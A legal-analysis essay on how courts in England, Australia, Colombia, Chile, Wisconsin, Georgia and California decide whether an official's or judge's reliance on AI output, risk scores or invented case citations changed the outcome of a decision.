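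The judge also considered what members of the public might have said if they could have read the assessments. As quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Bradbury and BBNPA*, he observed that Bradbury had had seven months to find a new point and that any new point "would surely have come to light by now", though Megarry would probably have been less confident.

A council on the Isle of Wight approved 473 houses without first publishing its agreement with the developer, which included a financial contribution. A judge refused to let a challenge on this ground go ahead. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision because the public might have persuaded the council to ask for a different sum, and the council's evidence did not show otherwise.

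The most important reversal came later in 2025. Ms Hippolyte's parent belonged to the Windrush generation, people who came to Britain from the Caribbean in the decades after the Second World War. Ms Hippolyte applied to stay permanently under a scheme for such families and was refused because she had not lived in Britain continuously. The Home Secretary could have waived that condition but never considered it. After hearing both sides argue about how the Home Secretary would have used this discretion, the trial judge decided that she would very likely have refused anyway. The Court of Appeal thought that he had wrongly assessed the merits of a decision nobody had taken. The Home Secretary had filed no evidence about what she would have done, and a court should not guess. Jackson notes in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act* that this was the first time the Court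 of Appeal had overturned a refusal of a remedy under the section.

The Administrative Court Blog's *First appellate reversal of “no substantial difference” finding* (2025) concludes that a public body normally needs a witness statement. The section does not specify who bears the burden of proof, but in practice the public body has to persuade the court. Green and Rowlands add that the statement should give a full and accurate account of how the decision was made, so that judges do not have to piece it together from documents or rely on what the lawyers tell them.

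The main criticism of section 31(2A) is that it draws judges into the merits, which judicial review is supposed to leave to officials. In 2020, in a case about a third runway at Heathrow, the Court of Appeal warned judges against entering this "forbidden territory". More recently it has told them to assess the error's impact on the actual decision, not to predict what the public body might have done. If a judge cannot tell what the impact was, the public body will usually fail the test. This approach is hard to reconcile with the section, which requires judges to consider what the outcome would have been without the error. It moves English law back towards the effect test and closer to LPDT.

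Judges still make predictions despite the guidance. In *R (BUJ) v LB Bromley* (2026), a London council failed to consult the users of an adult education centre before deciding to close it. The High Court accepted that they had something relevant to say about the need for specialist courses in that part of the borough. It still refused a remedy, because the council had fully explained its need to sell property and nothing that emerged from a consultation would have changed its mind. A council that has already decided on financial grounds can probably always provide such an explanation, so the ruling is much harder to defend than Bradbury, where the finished assessments matched what the committee had done.

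Judges have also accepted proof from a later decision, for which the FDA could not find a precedent in the US Supreme Court. A claimant named Coulthard challenged the ban on XL Bully dogs because ministers had not properly considered its effect on groups such as disabled people. The government later carried out an assessment that met the legal standard and kept the ban, so the judge concluded that a proper assessment at the start would not have changed the decision. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal of a remedy in 2025 and rejected the idea that a rule creating criminal offences must automatically fall outside the section. The later assessment is fairly weak evidence of what ministers would have done with a proper one from the start, because they had already announced the ban and were unlikely to reverse it on the basis of their own assessment.

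### Altrip: keeping the burden off the applicant

European Union law handles the problem of proof differently. The German municipality of Altrip and others challenged the approval of a flood-retention scheme near the Rhine, arguing that its environmental impact assessment was inadequate. In *Gemeinde Altrip* (case C-72/12, 2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts may disregard a procedural defect that made no difference to the decision. But they may not put any of the burden of proof on the applicant, and must rely instead on evidence from the developer and the authorities, and on the case file. They must also consider how serious the defect was, and in particular whether it deprived the public of a guarantee meant to let people get information and take part in the decision.

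The English text of the Altrip judgment lets a court disregard a defect if it is "conceivable" that the decision would have been the same. Taken alone, that test would excuse almost any defect. The applicant is protected mainly by the rule on the burden of proof, along with the instruction to consider the public's right to take part. An English judge who held it against Bradbury that she had not found a new point in seven months was doing something close to what Altrip forbids, although Altrip concerned a different environmental law.

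The Australian majority would say that the applicant's burden does little harm when the threshold is so low. That is true of LPDT but much less convincing in MZAPC, where the applicant had to prove what the tribunal had taken into account, which only the tribunal knew.

### When an official has used AI

People made all of these errors without help from a machine, and there is no leading case in which an Australian or British court applied either test to an official's use of AI. British and Australian rulings about AI have mostly concerned lawyers and litigants who cited invented cases. British judges have dealt with faulty software mainly in criminal appeals over Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, and the test in those appeals is whether the conviction is safe.

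In the British case *Evans v HMRC* (2025), a dispute about the disclosure of documents, the tax tribunal judge Christopher McNall said he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the papers. He had checked the summaries himself and had not used the software for legal research. Nobody had complained of an error in the summaries, so he did not need to apply a test of harm. Because he described how he used Copilot, a later court would at least know where to look for an error.

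Suppose a visa officer relies on a program's summary of a file, and the summary wrongly includes a conviction for fraud. If the officer cites the conviction in the refusal, an applicant in Australia should win as LPDT did, because the error contributed to a judgment about her character. She would lose if she had also failed a separate, compulsory condition, as Hossain had. In England, the Home Office would have to show that refusal was highly likely even without the conviction, which would be difficult if the officer had broad discretion.

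If the officer does not mention the conviction, the Australian applicant faces the difficulty that defeated the Indian man. She must prove that the officer took it into account, and courts can infer that officials attached no importance to matters they left out of their reasons. She might do better to argue that an officer who had read about a fraud conviction would not appear impartial to a reasonable observer. She would not have to prove what the officer was thinking, but she would still have to find out that the summary existed.

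English practice may help the applicant more at this point, even though the statute is harsher. Once she has shown an error, the Home Office needs to explain in a witness statement how the officer reached the decision, and a full and accurate account would have to mention the program. Even if the officer denied that the summary influenced the decision, she would know about the program and could ask for its output.

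Hippolyte's case is especially useful against an official who simply adopts a program's recommendation. If the law gives the official a discretion and nobody considers whether to use it, there is no human judgment for a court to examine. Evidence that the program would give the same answer again would show only what the program does. A court would normally cancel the decision and let an official make it. The government could reply that an official has since reviewed the file and reached the same result, and Coulthard's case gives that reply some support. The value of that review would depend on whether the reviewer saw the program's recommendation before making up her mind.

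## State v. Loomis and Colombia's ruling T-323: when the judge says the tool made no difference

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a judge's statement that the decision would have been the same without a computer-generated risk score. In ruling T-323 (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted a judge's claim to have decided the case before using ChatGPT. Both courts held that the judge had respected due process, the right to a fair procedure, so neither formally applied a harmless-error test. But both considered whether the program had affected the result, and both relied heavily on what the judge told them.

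### The risk score in Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped three more serious charges, but under the plea deal the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

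The judge received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending generally and violent reoffending. It compares the person with others who have similar histories, so it does not predict that individual's own likelihood of reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three risks. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them.

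Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a "high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, including his record on supervision, and the risk assessment suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in prison, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

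Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the scores because Northpointe kept its formula secret, that group data could not support an individual sentence, and that COMPAS wrongly used his sex as a factor. His expert, David Thompson, testified that judges did not even know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin and ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating the danger a person posed.

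### What the Wisconsin court allowed

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley of the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. Loomis could not see how the program weighed his answers, but he could check the answers, which included twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. She thought that taking account of sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on sex as a factor. A defendant in Wisconsin must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, which is a higher standard than more likely than not.

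Bradley took the argument about group data more seriously. She accepted that a sentence would raise due process problems if the score were the determinative factor. Judges may therefore use COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison or setting the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

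The court ordered that every background report containing COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

- Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how the program weighs the factors
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised the question of whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating as populations change
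- its makers intended it for corrections staff making decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but wanted the limit stated more clearly. She wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS, but that relying on it for the sentence would violate due process. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the program's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that the lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS worked, and that her colleagues had rejected Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

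The limits are hard to apply. A judge who finds that someone cannot safely live under supervision will usually send that person to prison, so the permitted use easily becomes the forbidden one. "Determinative" is also ambiguous, because in a close case a score can be one of four factors and still decide the sentence. Requiring the judge to list independent factors doesn't solve this. The list shows that those factors could support the sentence, not that they would have led to it without the score.

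### "Exactly the same"

Horne had not seen the new warnings when he sentenced Loomis. Bradley did not think this required a new hearing, partly because of what Horne had said when he refused Loomis's motion. Horne said that if the report had never mentioned COMPAS, "the sentence would have been exactly the same". He said he had identified the important factors in Loomis's history and offences and "then went to the COMPAS", which supported his assessment. Bradley concluded that Horne had given the scores "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer had also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. That concession is good evidence that the sentence was lawful without the score, but it doesn't show that Horne would have imposed the same sentence without it.

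Horne's statement addresses the same-result test. It is less helpful on the effect test, because he also said that the score "reinforced" his view, so the score may well have contributed to his conclusion. Bradley found no constitutional error in using the score. If there had been one, the state would have had to meet the Chapman standard.

The word "exactly" also makes Horne's claim a strong one. Loomis had picked up four new charges or arrests while on probation, so it is easy to believe that Horne would have refused him probation again, but harder to believe that a judge can know he would have chosen six years in prison rather than five.

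### The judge who asked ChatGPT

The Colombian case concerned a five-year-old boy in Cartagena who has autism. The Constitutional Court calls him Emilio and his mother Blanca to protect their privacy. His health insurer would not exempt him from the fees for his care, and Blanca, who lives in extreme poverty, could not afford them or the travel to his therapy. She brought a *tutela*, a fast lawsuit that protects fundamental rights. A municipal judge ordered the insurer to waive the fees and provide transport to therapy.

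The insurer appealed, and on 30 January 2023 a circuit judge upheld the order. He wrote in his ruling that he would use AI to extend the arguments for the decision he had adopted, and he included four questions with ChatGPT's answers. He had asked whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant such claims, whether the fees are a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled for claimants in similar cases. ChatGPT gave a plain yes to the first and last questions and a more qualified yes to the others.

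The Constitutional Court did not select the case at first, and took it only after two of its judges and the national ombudsman pressed it to examine the use of AI. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the court considered whether the circuit judge had denied the parties their "natural judge", the competent and impartial human judge whom the law assigns to a case.

The Constitutional Court found that the judge had made his decision before he consulted ChatGPT, because he had said so under oath, comparing the chatbot to a library catalogue, and because his written ruling followed that order. Of its eleven numbered parts, the eighth stated his conclusion, the ninth gave the constitutional provisions, and the tenth gave a 2016 precedent about another autistic boy whose insurer had charged fees and refused transport. In the eleventh, he found that the insurer had not disproved the family's poverty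 and that the fees kept Emilio from getting care. He turned to ChatGPT only after that. *La sentenza T-323/2024*, an Italian academic commentary, notes the care the Court took to establish that the decision came first.

The Constitutional Court held that ChatGPT had not replaced the circuit judge and that his ruling was completely valid, because he had weighed the evidence, applied the law and reached the decision himself. The court still criticised him for misusing the tool. ChatGPT had attributed the exemption to a 2015 law that contains a national development plan and does not govern these fees. The judge had also asked the chatbot directly how he should resolve the case, and had given it almost no context.

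The Constitutional Court then checked the merits and found that other laws did exempt Emilio from the charges. It strengthened the order by extending the transport to all his medical appointments and requiring the insurer to tell clinics to stop charging him. The outcome would therefore also have passed a same-result test, but the Court did not rely on that when it found that the judge had respected due process. One intervener had asked the Court to keep the result and strike out the ChatGPT passages, but it left the ruling valid as a whole.

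### The duties T-323 set for judges

The Constitutional Court declined to ban AI from the courts because it thought a ban would be naive. Judges may use AI for administration, for correcting and summarising text, and as support for their work, but not to replace their own reasoning when they interpret facts, weigh evidence, write their reasons or decide a case. They may ask a general chatbot a descriptive question, such as what autism is, if they take responsibility for checking the answer, but they may not ask it how to resolve a case.

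The Court set out twelve principles and explained three in detail. Transparency requires a judge to tell the parties that she used AI, explain why she needed it and how it works, and disclose the data she used and the output's place in the decision. Responsibility requires her to understand the tool and verify its output. Privacy requires her to protect the parties' personal data. The Cartagena judge fully met only the privacy requirement.

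An experiment by the Constitutional Court showed that copying out questions and answers was not enough for transparency. In March 2024 two members of its staff put the circuit judge's questions to ChatGPT, one presenting herself as a labour judge and the other as a law student. The answers varied with who was asking. Both were told that the exemption could depend on several factors, whereas the circuit judge had received an unqualified yes. The Court concluded that his account of how he had used the tool was incomplete. The experiment shows that context affects ChatGPT's answers, but not what it would have told him in January 2023 if he had asked differently.

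The Court applied these duties to judges across the country and ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that runs the judiciary, to issue guidelines within four months. The council sent the ruling to all judicial staff in October 2024 (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024). In *Corte Constitucional fija límites al uso de la IA en la justicia*, Ceballos (2026) reports that the national commission that disciplines judges has also set limits on the use of AI. An advantage of discipline is that it doesn't require proof that a careless use of AI changed the result.

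### The case for believing the judge

The judge is usually the only person who knows how she reached her decision. In Hippolyte's case, English judges held it against the Home Secretary that she gave no evidence of how the decision was made, and it would be odd to ask for such evidence and then never believe it.

A judge's account can also be checked against the rest of the record. Horne's fits the reasons he gave at sentencing and Loomis's long history of failing on supervision. The record supports the Cartagena judge's account more strongly. The precedent he relied on can't have come from the ChatGPT answers he quoted, because they cite no cases. The constitutional provisions he listed don't include the law ChatGPT got wrong. Without the four answers, his ruling still contains a complete argument for the same result.

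In practice, too, if the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had ordered a new hearing, the case would probably have gone back to Horne, who had already said what he would do. Roggensack added that appeal judges presume a sentence is reasonable because the trial judge saw the defendant and is best placed to weigh the relevant factors.

### The case against

Horne was defending his own sentence, and because he did so while ruling on Loomis's motion, no lawyer could cross-examine him. He had already publicly committed himself to the sentence, which made it much easier to say that the score had changed nothing. Experimenters can measure how far an algorithm's advice moves people by comparing those who saw it with those who did not, but a judge cannot make that comparison for his own decision.

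American law is much more suspicious of jurors. Rule 606(b) would stop them from assuring a court that a tool made no difference to their verdict. Judges are treated differently partly because they must give reasons for their decisions, so a judge's later explanation seems like part of her job. That is a reason to let judges explain themselves, but it doesn't suggest that they notice influences better than jurors do.

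The Cartagena judge's claim is easier to verify than Horne's. In the terms of MZAPC, the Cartagena judge mainly testified about a historical fact, that he had decided before he opened ChatGPT, while Horne offered a conjecture about what he would have done. Judges can remember the order in which they did things, and documents may confirm it, but they can only infer what would have happened in a hearing that never took place.

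Even so, the Colombian evidence is weaker than the Constitutional Court's confident language suggests. The order of a written ruling shows only how the judge presented his reasoning, and a judge who had started with ChatGPT could have written the same eleven parts with the chatbot at the end. The same judge wrote the ruling and gave the sworn statement, so the statement does not independently confirm the ruling, although he wrote the ruling before anyone had challenged him. He had also assured the Court that he had verified ChatGPT's answers, yet they included the wrong law. That doesn't show that he lied about the sequence, but it is a reason to want more evidence than his word, such as a dated draft or the time of the conversation in his ChatGPT account.

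Both cases also give judges a reason to say less about how they used a tool. Under Loomis, a judge can protect a sentence by listing the score as one of several factors, while a judge who admits that the score was decisive will probably have her sentence overturned. In Colombia, the Cartagena judge drew a national inquiry because he disclosed that he had used AI, and the Corte Constitucional observed that such uses had come to light only when judges declared them. Taking judges at their word therefore works best with those who are open about using AI, who are also the least likely to need checking.

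### When the timeline points the other way

A timeline can also be evidence against a judge. In a Colombian trial for sexual offences against a child, the defence found a draft conviction in the digital case file before the closing arguments. The draft already assessed the evidence and imposed 18 years in prison, and it showed signs of AI use. According to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*, Colombia's Supreme Court reversed a decision of the Cali tribunal and upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial.

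Deciding early protected the Cartagena judge because he already had all the arguments and consulted ChatGPT only afterwards. In the other case, the defence had not finished. A defendant has little reason to accept a judge's assurance that the document was only a working draft and that she was still open to persuasion, even though it might be true. This applies whether a clerk or a chatbot wrote the draft.

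A timeline is not much use when the false material is part of the reasoning. In Sincelejo, a tribunal ended a lawsuit because it had been inactive for two years. The claimant argued that her request to seize money had interrupted that period. The tribunal answered that a step taken after the deadline cannot interrupt the period, and quoted a passage that it attributed to a Supreme Court ruling. The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STC17832-2025* (2025) reproduces the passage. The law firm Castillo Grau Abogados reports in *A Historic Turning Point* that the Supreme Court annulled the tribunal's judgment because such quotations did not exist in the rulings it cited, and that the Court warned about unverified use of AI. Even if the tribunal's judges had made up their minds before anyone inserted the quotation, it was part of the justification they gave the claimant. In the Cartagena ruling, by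 contrast, the argument was complete before the chatbot's text began.

It can be hard to tell whether judges reached a decision before the AI wrote the reasons for it. On 6 October 2026 the Santiago Court of Appeal in Chile signed a ruling about an unpaid debt of about $54,600 that still contained the instructions to the AI. According to La Prensa Austral's *Escándalo en tribunales* (2026), the instructions were to act as an appeal judge and draft the reasoning of a judgment "[rejecting/upholding]" the appeal. The brackets look like a template in which a person chooses the result and the program then writes reasons for it. If so, the judges decided first, as in Cartagena. But nobody had deleted either alternative, so the text doesn't show that anyone made the choice before the program started writing.

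The more troubling discovery is in *Aquí tienes la parte considerativa y resolutiva* (Miranda Lozano, 2026), which found AI replies pasted word for word into nine rulings from different Chilean courts. The title means "here you have the reasoning and the operative part", the operative part being where a court announces its decision. Leftover text of this kind led an Argentine court to annul a conviction. The judges in the Chilean cases may still have told the program what to decide, in which case T-323 would offer some support for the results. But under T-323, a judge who leaves the reasoning to a program violates due process even if she chose the outcome herself.

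## Georgia and California: court orders that cited invented cases

Unlike the Cartagena judge, who had a complete argument of his own before ChatGPT's answers began, trial judges in Georgia and California have signed orders whose legal support was partly or wholly invented. In four appeals between June 2025 and May 2026, appeal courts cancelled three of these orders and let the fourth stand. In all four, a lawyer had given the judge the invented cases, whereas the errors in Judge Wingate's withdrawn orders in Mississippi came from his own chambers.

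### Shahid v. Esaam: an order nobody could review

Nimat Shahid had moved to Texas after she and her husband separated in 2021. She argued that he had not searched for her properly before giving notice by publication. If she was right, the court that granted the divorce in July 2022 had no jurisdiction over her. The trial judge held a hearing and then refused to reopen the case, in the order that cited two invented decisions.

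The wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, which would usually have defeated her appeal. An appellant in Georgia who disputes a judge's findings of fact has to obtain a transcript at her own expense, and without one, appeal judges normally presume that the trial judge got the facts right. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, relied on this rule. The rule is real, but the two cases Lynch cited for it have nothing to do with missing transcripts.

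Judge Watkins answered that the rule depends on a presumption that trial courts follow the law, and that a party can rebut this presumption. Shahid had rebutted it by pointing out that neither case in the order exists. The order was therefore defective on its face, and the appeal judges could not conduct "any meaningful appellate review" of her argument. They ordered a new hearing and made Lynch pay Shahid $2,500, the maximum penalty. Of the 15 citations in Lynch's appeal brief, 11 were invented or irrelevant, including the one supporting her request for legal fees. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that he had not seen a court note before that a judge's own order contained such citations.

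The Georgia judges did not ask whether the invented cases had swayed the trial judge or whether the husband had searched hard enough. They could not easily have answered the second question, because they had no record of what he told the trial judge. With a transcript, they could have compared his efforts with genuine Georgia law, including a 2015 decision that Shahid cited. So the ruling establishes that the winner of an order resting on invented cases loses the benefit of the doubt, but not that such an order can never be reviewed. The effect resembles a presumption of prejudice, except that the husband had no chance to rebut it on appeal.

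### Payne v. State: a murder case sent back without a ruling on the merits

In 2019 Hannah Payne chased a driver named Kenneth Herring after a traffic collision and shot him dead. A jury convicted her of murder in 2023, and she is serving life plus 13 years. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Supreme Court hears oral arguments in Hannah Payne appeal*, she mainly argues that her trial lawyer failed to request jury instructions about citizen's arrest, the law on when a private person may detain a suspect. Under Strickland, she has to show a reasonable probability that a competent lawyer would have got a different verdict.

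The trial judge, Jewel Scott, refused a new trial in September 2025 by signing an order that the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had largely prepared. At the Georgia Supreme Court hearing six months later, a justice pointed out that the order contained at least five citations to nonexistent cases and at least five to cases that did not support the points they were cited for. Leslie replied that she did not believe those citations had been in her draft, which somebody had revised. Law&Crime reported that her draft was 37 pages long and the judge's order 33, with the same number of citations in each. Nine days after the hearing, Leslie admitted that she had used AI to draft both the order and her briefs and had not checked the citations.

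Payne had never objected to them. Her appellate lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, told the justices that he had not noticed them, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The justices took up the matter themselves.

Justice Land (2026), in *Payne v. State*, wrote that the filings had "sidetracked" the Georgia Supreme Court from deciding the merits. The court cancelled Judge Scott's order because it contained numerous fictitious or misattributed citations, and told her court to issue a new order without such citations. Neither side's lawyers may draft the new order. The court also suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and admonished her office. Two justices dissented only from the admonishment of the office.

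Land did not discuss whether the invented cases had affected Judge Scott's decision or whether Payne's complaint about her trial lawyer had merit. The justices could arguably have decided the complaint themselves, since they had the trial record and could look up the law on incompetent lawyers without the order. Their reluctance is understandable, because the State's brief in their own court was also unreliable. Leslie had withdrawn nine of its authorities, which left the justices without a trustworthy argument from the State.

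Land based the court's power to act on its authority to control its own proceedings and to punish breaches of its rules. The remedy seems designed more to protect the courts from false law than to repair an injury to Payne, which may be why nobody held her lawyer's silence against her. She does not get a new trial or necessarily a new hearing, and Judge Scott may refuse her again, citing real cases. As of early December 2026, there was no known report of what the replacement order decided. Another refusal would be weak evidence that the invented cases had made no difference, because the same judge would have been reconsidering a result she had already signed.

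The ban on drafting by either side's lawyers may matter more. Georgia's chief justice, Nels Peterson, thinks lawyers who file invented cases do "relatively minimal" harm as long as judges read the cases cited to them, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026). An order that cites a nonexistent case shows that the judge did not check that citation, and it raises the suspicion that she did not check the rest of the draft. A new order written in her own chambers would at least contain the court's own reasons.

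### Torres Campos v. Munoz: the loser's lawyer wrote the order

Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog named Kyra, which had stayed with Leslie Ann Munoz when their domestic partnership ended. Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free. In a letter to the other side, Bonar cited two decisions about the importance of emotional well-being and stability in custody disputes. The first, *Marriage of Twigg*, does not exist, and the page she gave for it belongs to a criminal case. The second, *Marriage of Teegarden*, does not exist as she cited it, though a real case of that name concerned financial support for a husband with lupus. Munoz then cited *Twigg* in her sworn statement to the court.

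A commissioner sitting as a temporary judge heard both former partners in September 2024 and refused the request. She told Torres's lawyer to write up the order, although Torres had lost. The lawyer's draft cited both Twigg and Teegarden, and the commissioner approved it as matching her decision at the hearing. Torres's side did not point out that the cases were invented until it tried to revive his appeal, which the court had dismissed because he had filed no opening brief. Bonar then insisted that Twigg was genuine and supplied a false date and two more false references for it.

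Nobody established that a chatbot invented Twigg. Munoz had found it in a Reddit article by a blogger and animal rescuer who writes about divorce and custody. Bonar conceded only that she might have got the further details from AI. The appeal judges would have reasoned about the error in the same way whatever its origin.

In the California Court of Appeal's *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), Justice Buchanan held that a judge abuses her discretion if she relies "in material part" on fictional cases. Appeal judges normally defer to discretionary decisions, but not to those based on a mistaken view of the law. Buchanan accepted that the former partners' well-being may be a proper consideration, and that the commissioner could have reached the same result by applying real law. The error was in her reasoning, because the invented holdings "may have influenced the weight" she gave to that factor.

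This definition already includes a mild test of effect. A judge who cites one invented case after four genuine ones has probably not relied on it in material part, so under Buchanan's definition she may not have made a reversible error. When the reliance is material, the possibility that the invented case influenced the decision is enough to make it an abuse of discretion, even if the result might have been lawful anyway. Buchanan did not have to decide whether the losing side must then also prove prejudice. He cited Shahid for the point that fake cases had prevented meaningful review, but he did not mention the missing transcript, and that omission makes the Georgia ruling seem broader than its facts support.

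The court nonetheless upheld the order because Torres had forfeited the complaint. His lawyer had drafted the order with the false citations in it, and lawyers must verify every citation they file. She had also failed to object before the commissioner signed it, despite ample opportunity. The forfeiture rule encourages parties to raise mistakes while the trial judge can still correct them, instead of saving them for appeal. Buchanan was confident that a timely objection would have prevented the error.

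An appeals court may excuse a forfeiture, but Buchanan declined because that would also excuse the lawyer's breach of her duty to the court. He fined Bonar $5,000. So both lawyers were at fault, and Torres lost his appeal even though he had probably never heard of Twigg.

The court did not reach the question of harm, and the answer would not have been obvious. The commissioner had announced her decision before anyone drafted the order, just as the Cartagena judge said he had decided before opening ChatGPT. But she had already received Munoz's statement, which cited Twigg, so the invented case could have influenced her at the hearing. The order also included a finding that Torres had no substantial relationship with the dog because he had not visited it in the past year. That finding needs no precedent and might have supported the refusal by itself, much as Sorwar Hossain's unpaid debt supported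 the refusal of his visa.

Torres also argued that judges should apply a set list of factors when they divide up pets. This argument failed because there was no transcript or agreed summary of the hearing. Buchanan noted that a transcript might have shown that the commissioner had considered those factors, or that any mistake about them was harmless. Shahid had no transcript either, but she won because the invented cases had removed the presumption in favour of the trial judge. Torres's argument about the factors had nothing to do with invented cases, so the presumption remained.

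### How far forfeiture reaches

Buchanan rightly called the circumstances highly unusual, since a losing party rarely drafts the error into the order himself. But he also based his decision on the failure to speak up, and other judges have become impatient with lawyers who overlook cases their opponents invented. ABA Journal names the federal court for northern Mississippi and the Seventh Circuit among courts that have recently faulted lawyers for this.

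A strict version of that rule would have left Payne without relief, because her lawyer missed the false citations both before and after the judge signed the order. There are good reasons to treat her differently, since the prosecutor drafted the order and she was serving a life sentence. But those reasons concern fairness to Payne, whereas Buchanan was mostly about what lawyers owe to courts. No court has yet decided which concern should prevail when a party's only fault is failing to check the citations.

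The forfeiture rule should apply less strictly when the fabrication first appears in the judge's ruling. Buchanan's definition covers only objections that a party could have made, and a party can't object to a citation that neither side put forward until after reading the ruling. That party may still have to ask the trial judge to reconsider before appealing. Forfeiture is also hard on people without lawyers, who are often the least able to search a legal database. Buchanan didn't have to consider them, since both parties in the dispute over Kyra had lawyers.

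### H. C. v. Contreras: a judge copied the brief after a warning

A mother in Fresno accused the father of her young son, H. C., of hitting the boy and asked for a protective order against him. A doctor she had hired examined photographs of an injury to the boy's neck and found it consistent with both abuse and the father's explanation. Child protection officials opened an investigation after another doctor reported that the boy said his father had pushed him down four times. The father denied everything. The trial judge heard four days of evidence and then received written closing arguments.

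The father's brief cited an invented case, *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005), for a definition of disturbing someone's peace. It also wrongly stated that abuse must put the victim in reasonable fear of imminent serious injury. California's statute lists four kinds of abuse, any one of which is enough, and the first is causing or trying to cause bodily injury. The mother's lawyer promptly pointed out both errors in her reply.

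The judge ruled for the father anyway and copied that part of his brief almost word for word. She changed the mother's name to "Mother" but left out the same space after a section symbol, which the appeal judges took as a sign that she had copied and pasted.

In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), Justice Snauffer applied Buchanan's reasoning and found a clear abuse of discretion. Misstating the statute was probably more damaging than citing the invented case. The mother mainly alleged that the father had hit the boy, and a judge who thought the law required fear of serious injury might have refused the order even if she believed that he had. The invented case concerned a different kind of abuse, so a judge who cited it but stated the statute correctly could still have decided the main accusation properly.

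Snauffer then rested the reversal partly on the outcome, which the other three courts had not done. He wrote that "our confidence in the outcome is sufficiently undermined", and cited an earlier decision holding that this is enough to meet the California constitution's standard of prejudice. This wording is close to Strickland's, so the mother did not have to show that she would probably have won.

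He discussed the point very briefly, without weighing the doctors' opinions or the other testimony. His confidence seems to have depended on the kind of error and on the judge's disregard of a warning. That inference is reasonable when the judge may have applied the wrong definition of abuse to evidence that could support either side. It would be less convincing if, for instance, hospital records had shown that the father was abroad on the day of every alleged injury.

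The judge had also ignored the mother's request for a statement of decision, a document in which a California judge explains the facts and law behind the result of a non-jury trial. According to the California Court of Appeal, failing to provide one is subject to harmless-error analysis, but can require reversal when appeal judges need the statement to review the main issues. Snauffer found that they needed it here. The ruling contained a copied argument instead of the judge's own reasons, and the judge gave no later explanation.

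The California Court of Appeal sent the case to a different judge. A new judge has no earlier result to defend, so the main doubt about asking Judge Scott to rule again in Payne's case does not apply here. But the new judge has not seen the witnesses, so the parties may have to repeat much of a four-day hearing, possibly including painful evidence about a child. The new decision will also give little indication of what the first judge would have decided under the right law.

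The decision about Kyra is officially published, so California lawyers can cite it as precedent. The decision about H. C. is not officially published, and state rules mostly forbid courts and parties to rely on it. It therefore has almost no formal authority, although it is the only one of the four rulings that clearly tests the effect on the outcome.

### The tipsy coachman

The right-result rule lets an appeal court uphold a correct decision even if the lower court's reasoning was wrong. American lawyers sometimes call it the tipsy coachman rule. The name goes back to *Lee v. Porter*, an 1879 case in which Georgia's Supreme Court quoted Oliver Goldsmith's lines about a drunken coachman whose chariot still got home. Florida courts in particular still use the phrase.

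The rule rests on the idea that an appeal challenges a court's judgment, not its explanation. If a trial judge dismisses a claim because of an invented case, but a genuine statute also bars the claim because the claimant sued too late, a new hearing would produce the same dismissal. The appeal judges can confirm this by reading the statute and checking the dates. They do not have to guess how the trial judge would have reasoned without the invented case, because the law allows only one result.

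Upholding a decision because the result was right works less well when a case could properly end in more than one way. A family judge deciding about a dog, or about whether a father hit his son, has to choose what to believe and how much weight to give it. An appeal court could find the result right only by making those choices itself. The same difficulty arose in Chenery.

Payne's case is the one where the rule could most plausibly have helped the State. Whether a lawyer was incompetent and whether that undermines confidence in a verdict are largely legal questions, which appeal courts often decide for themselves. If the justices had been sure that no competent lawyer needed to ask for an instruction on citizen's arrest, they could have upheld the refusal of a new trial on that ground and punished Leslie separately. They did not explain why they chose not to.

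### Mixon's case for automatic reversal

James Mixon, the managing attorney of one of California's appeal courts, thinks the tipsy coachman rule should not excuse invented law. In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (Mixon, 2026), published a month before the ruling on Kyra, he argues that California should treat fabricated authority as reversible error per se. The losing side would not have to show that the error caused prejudice, and the winner could not save the order by showing that it didn't. He reasons that appeal judges cannot review a decision that rests on cases that don't exist.

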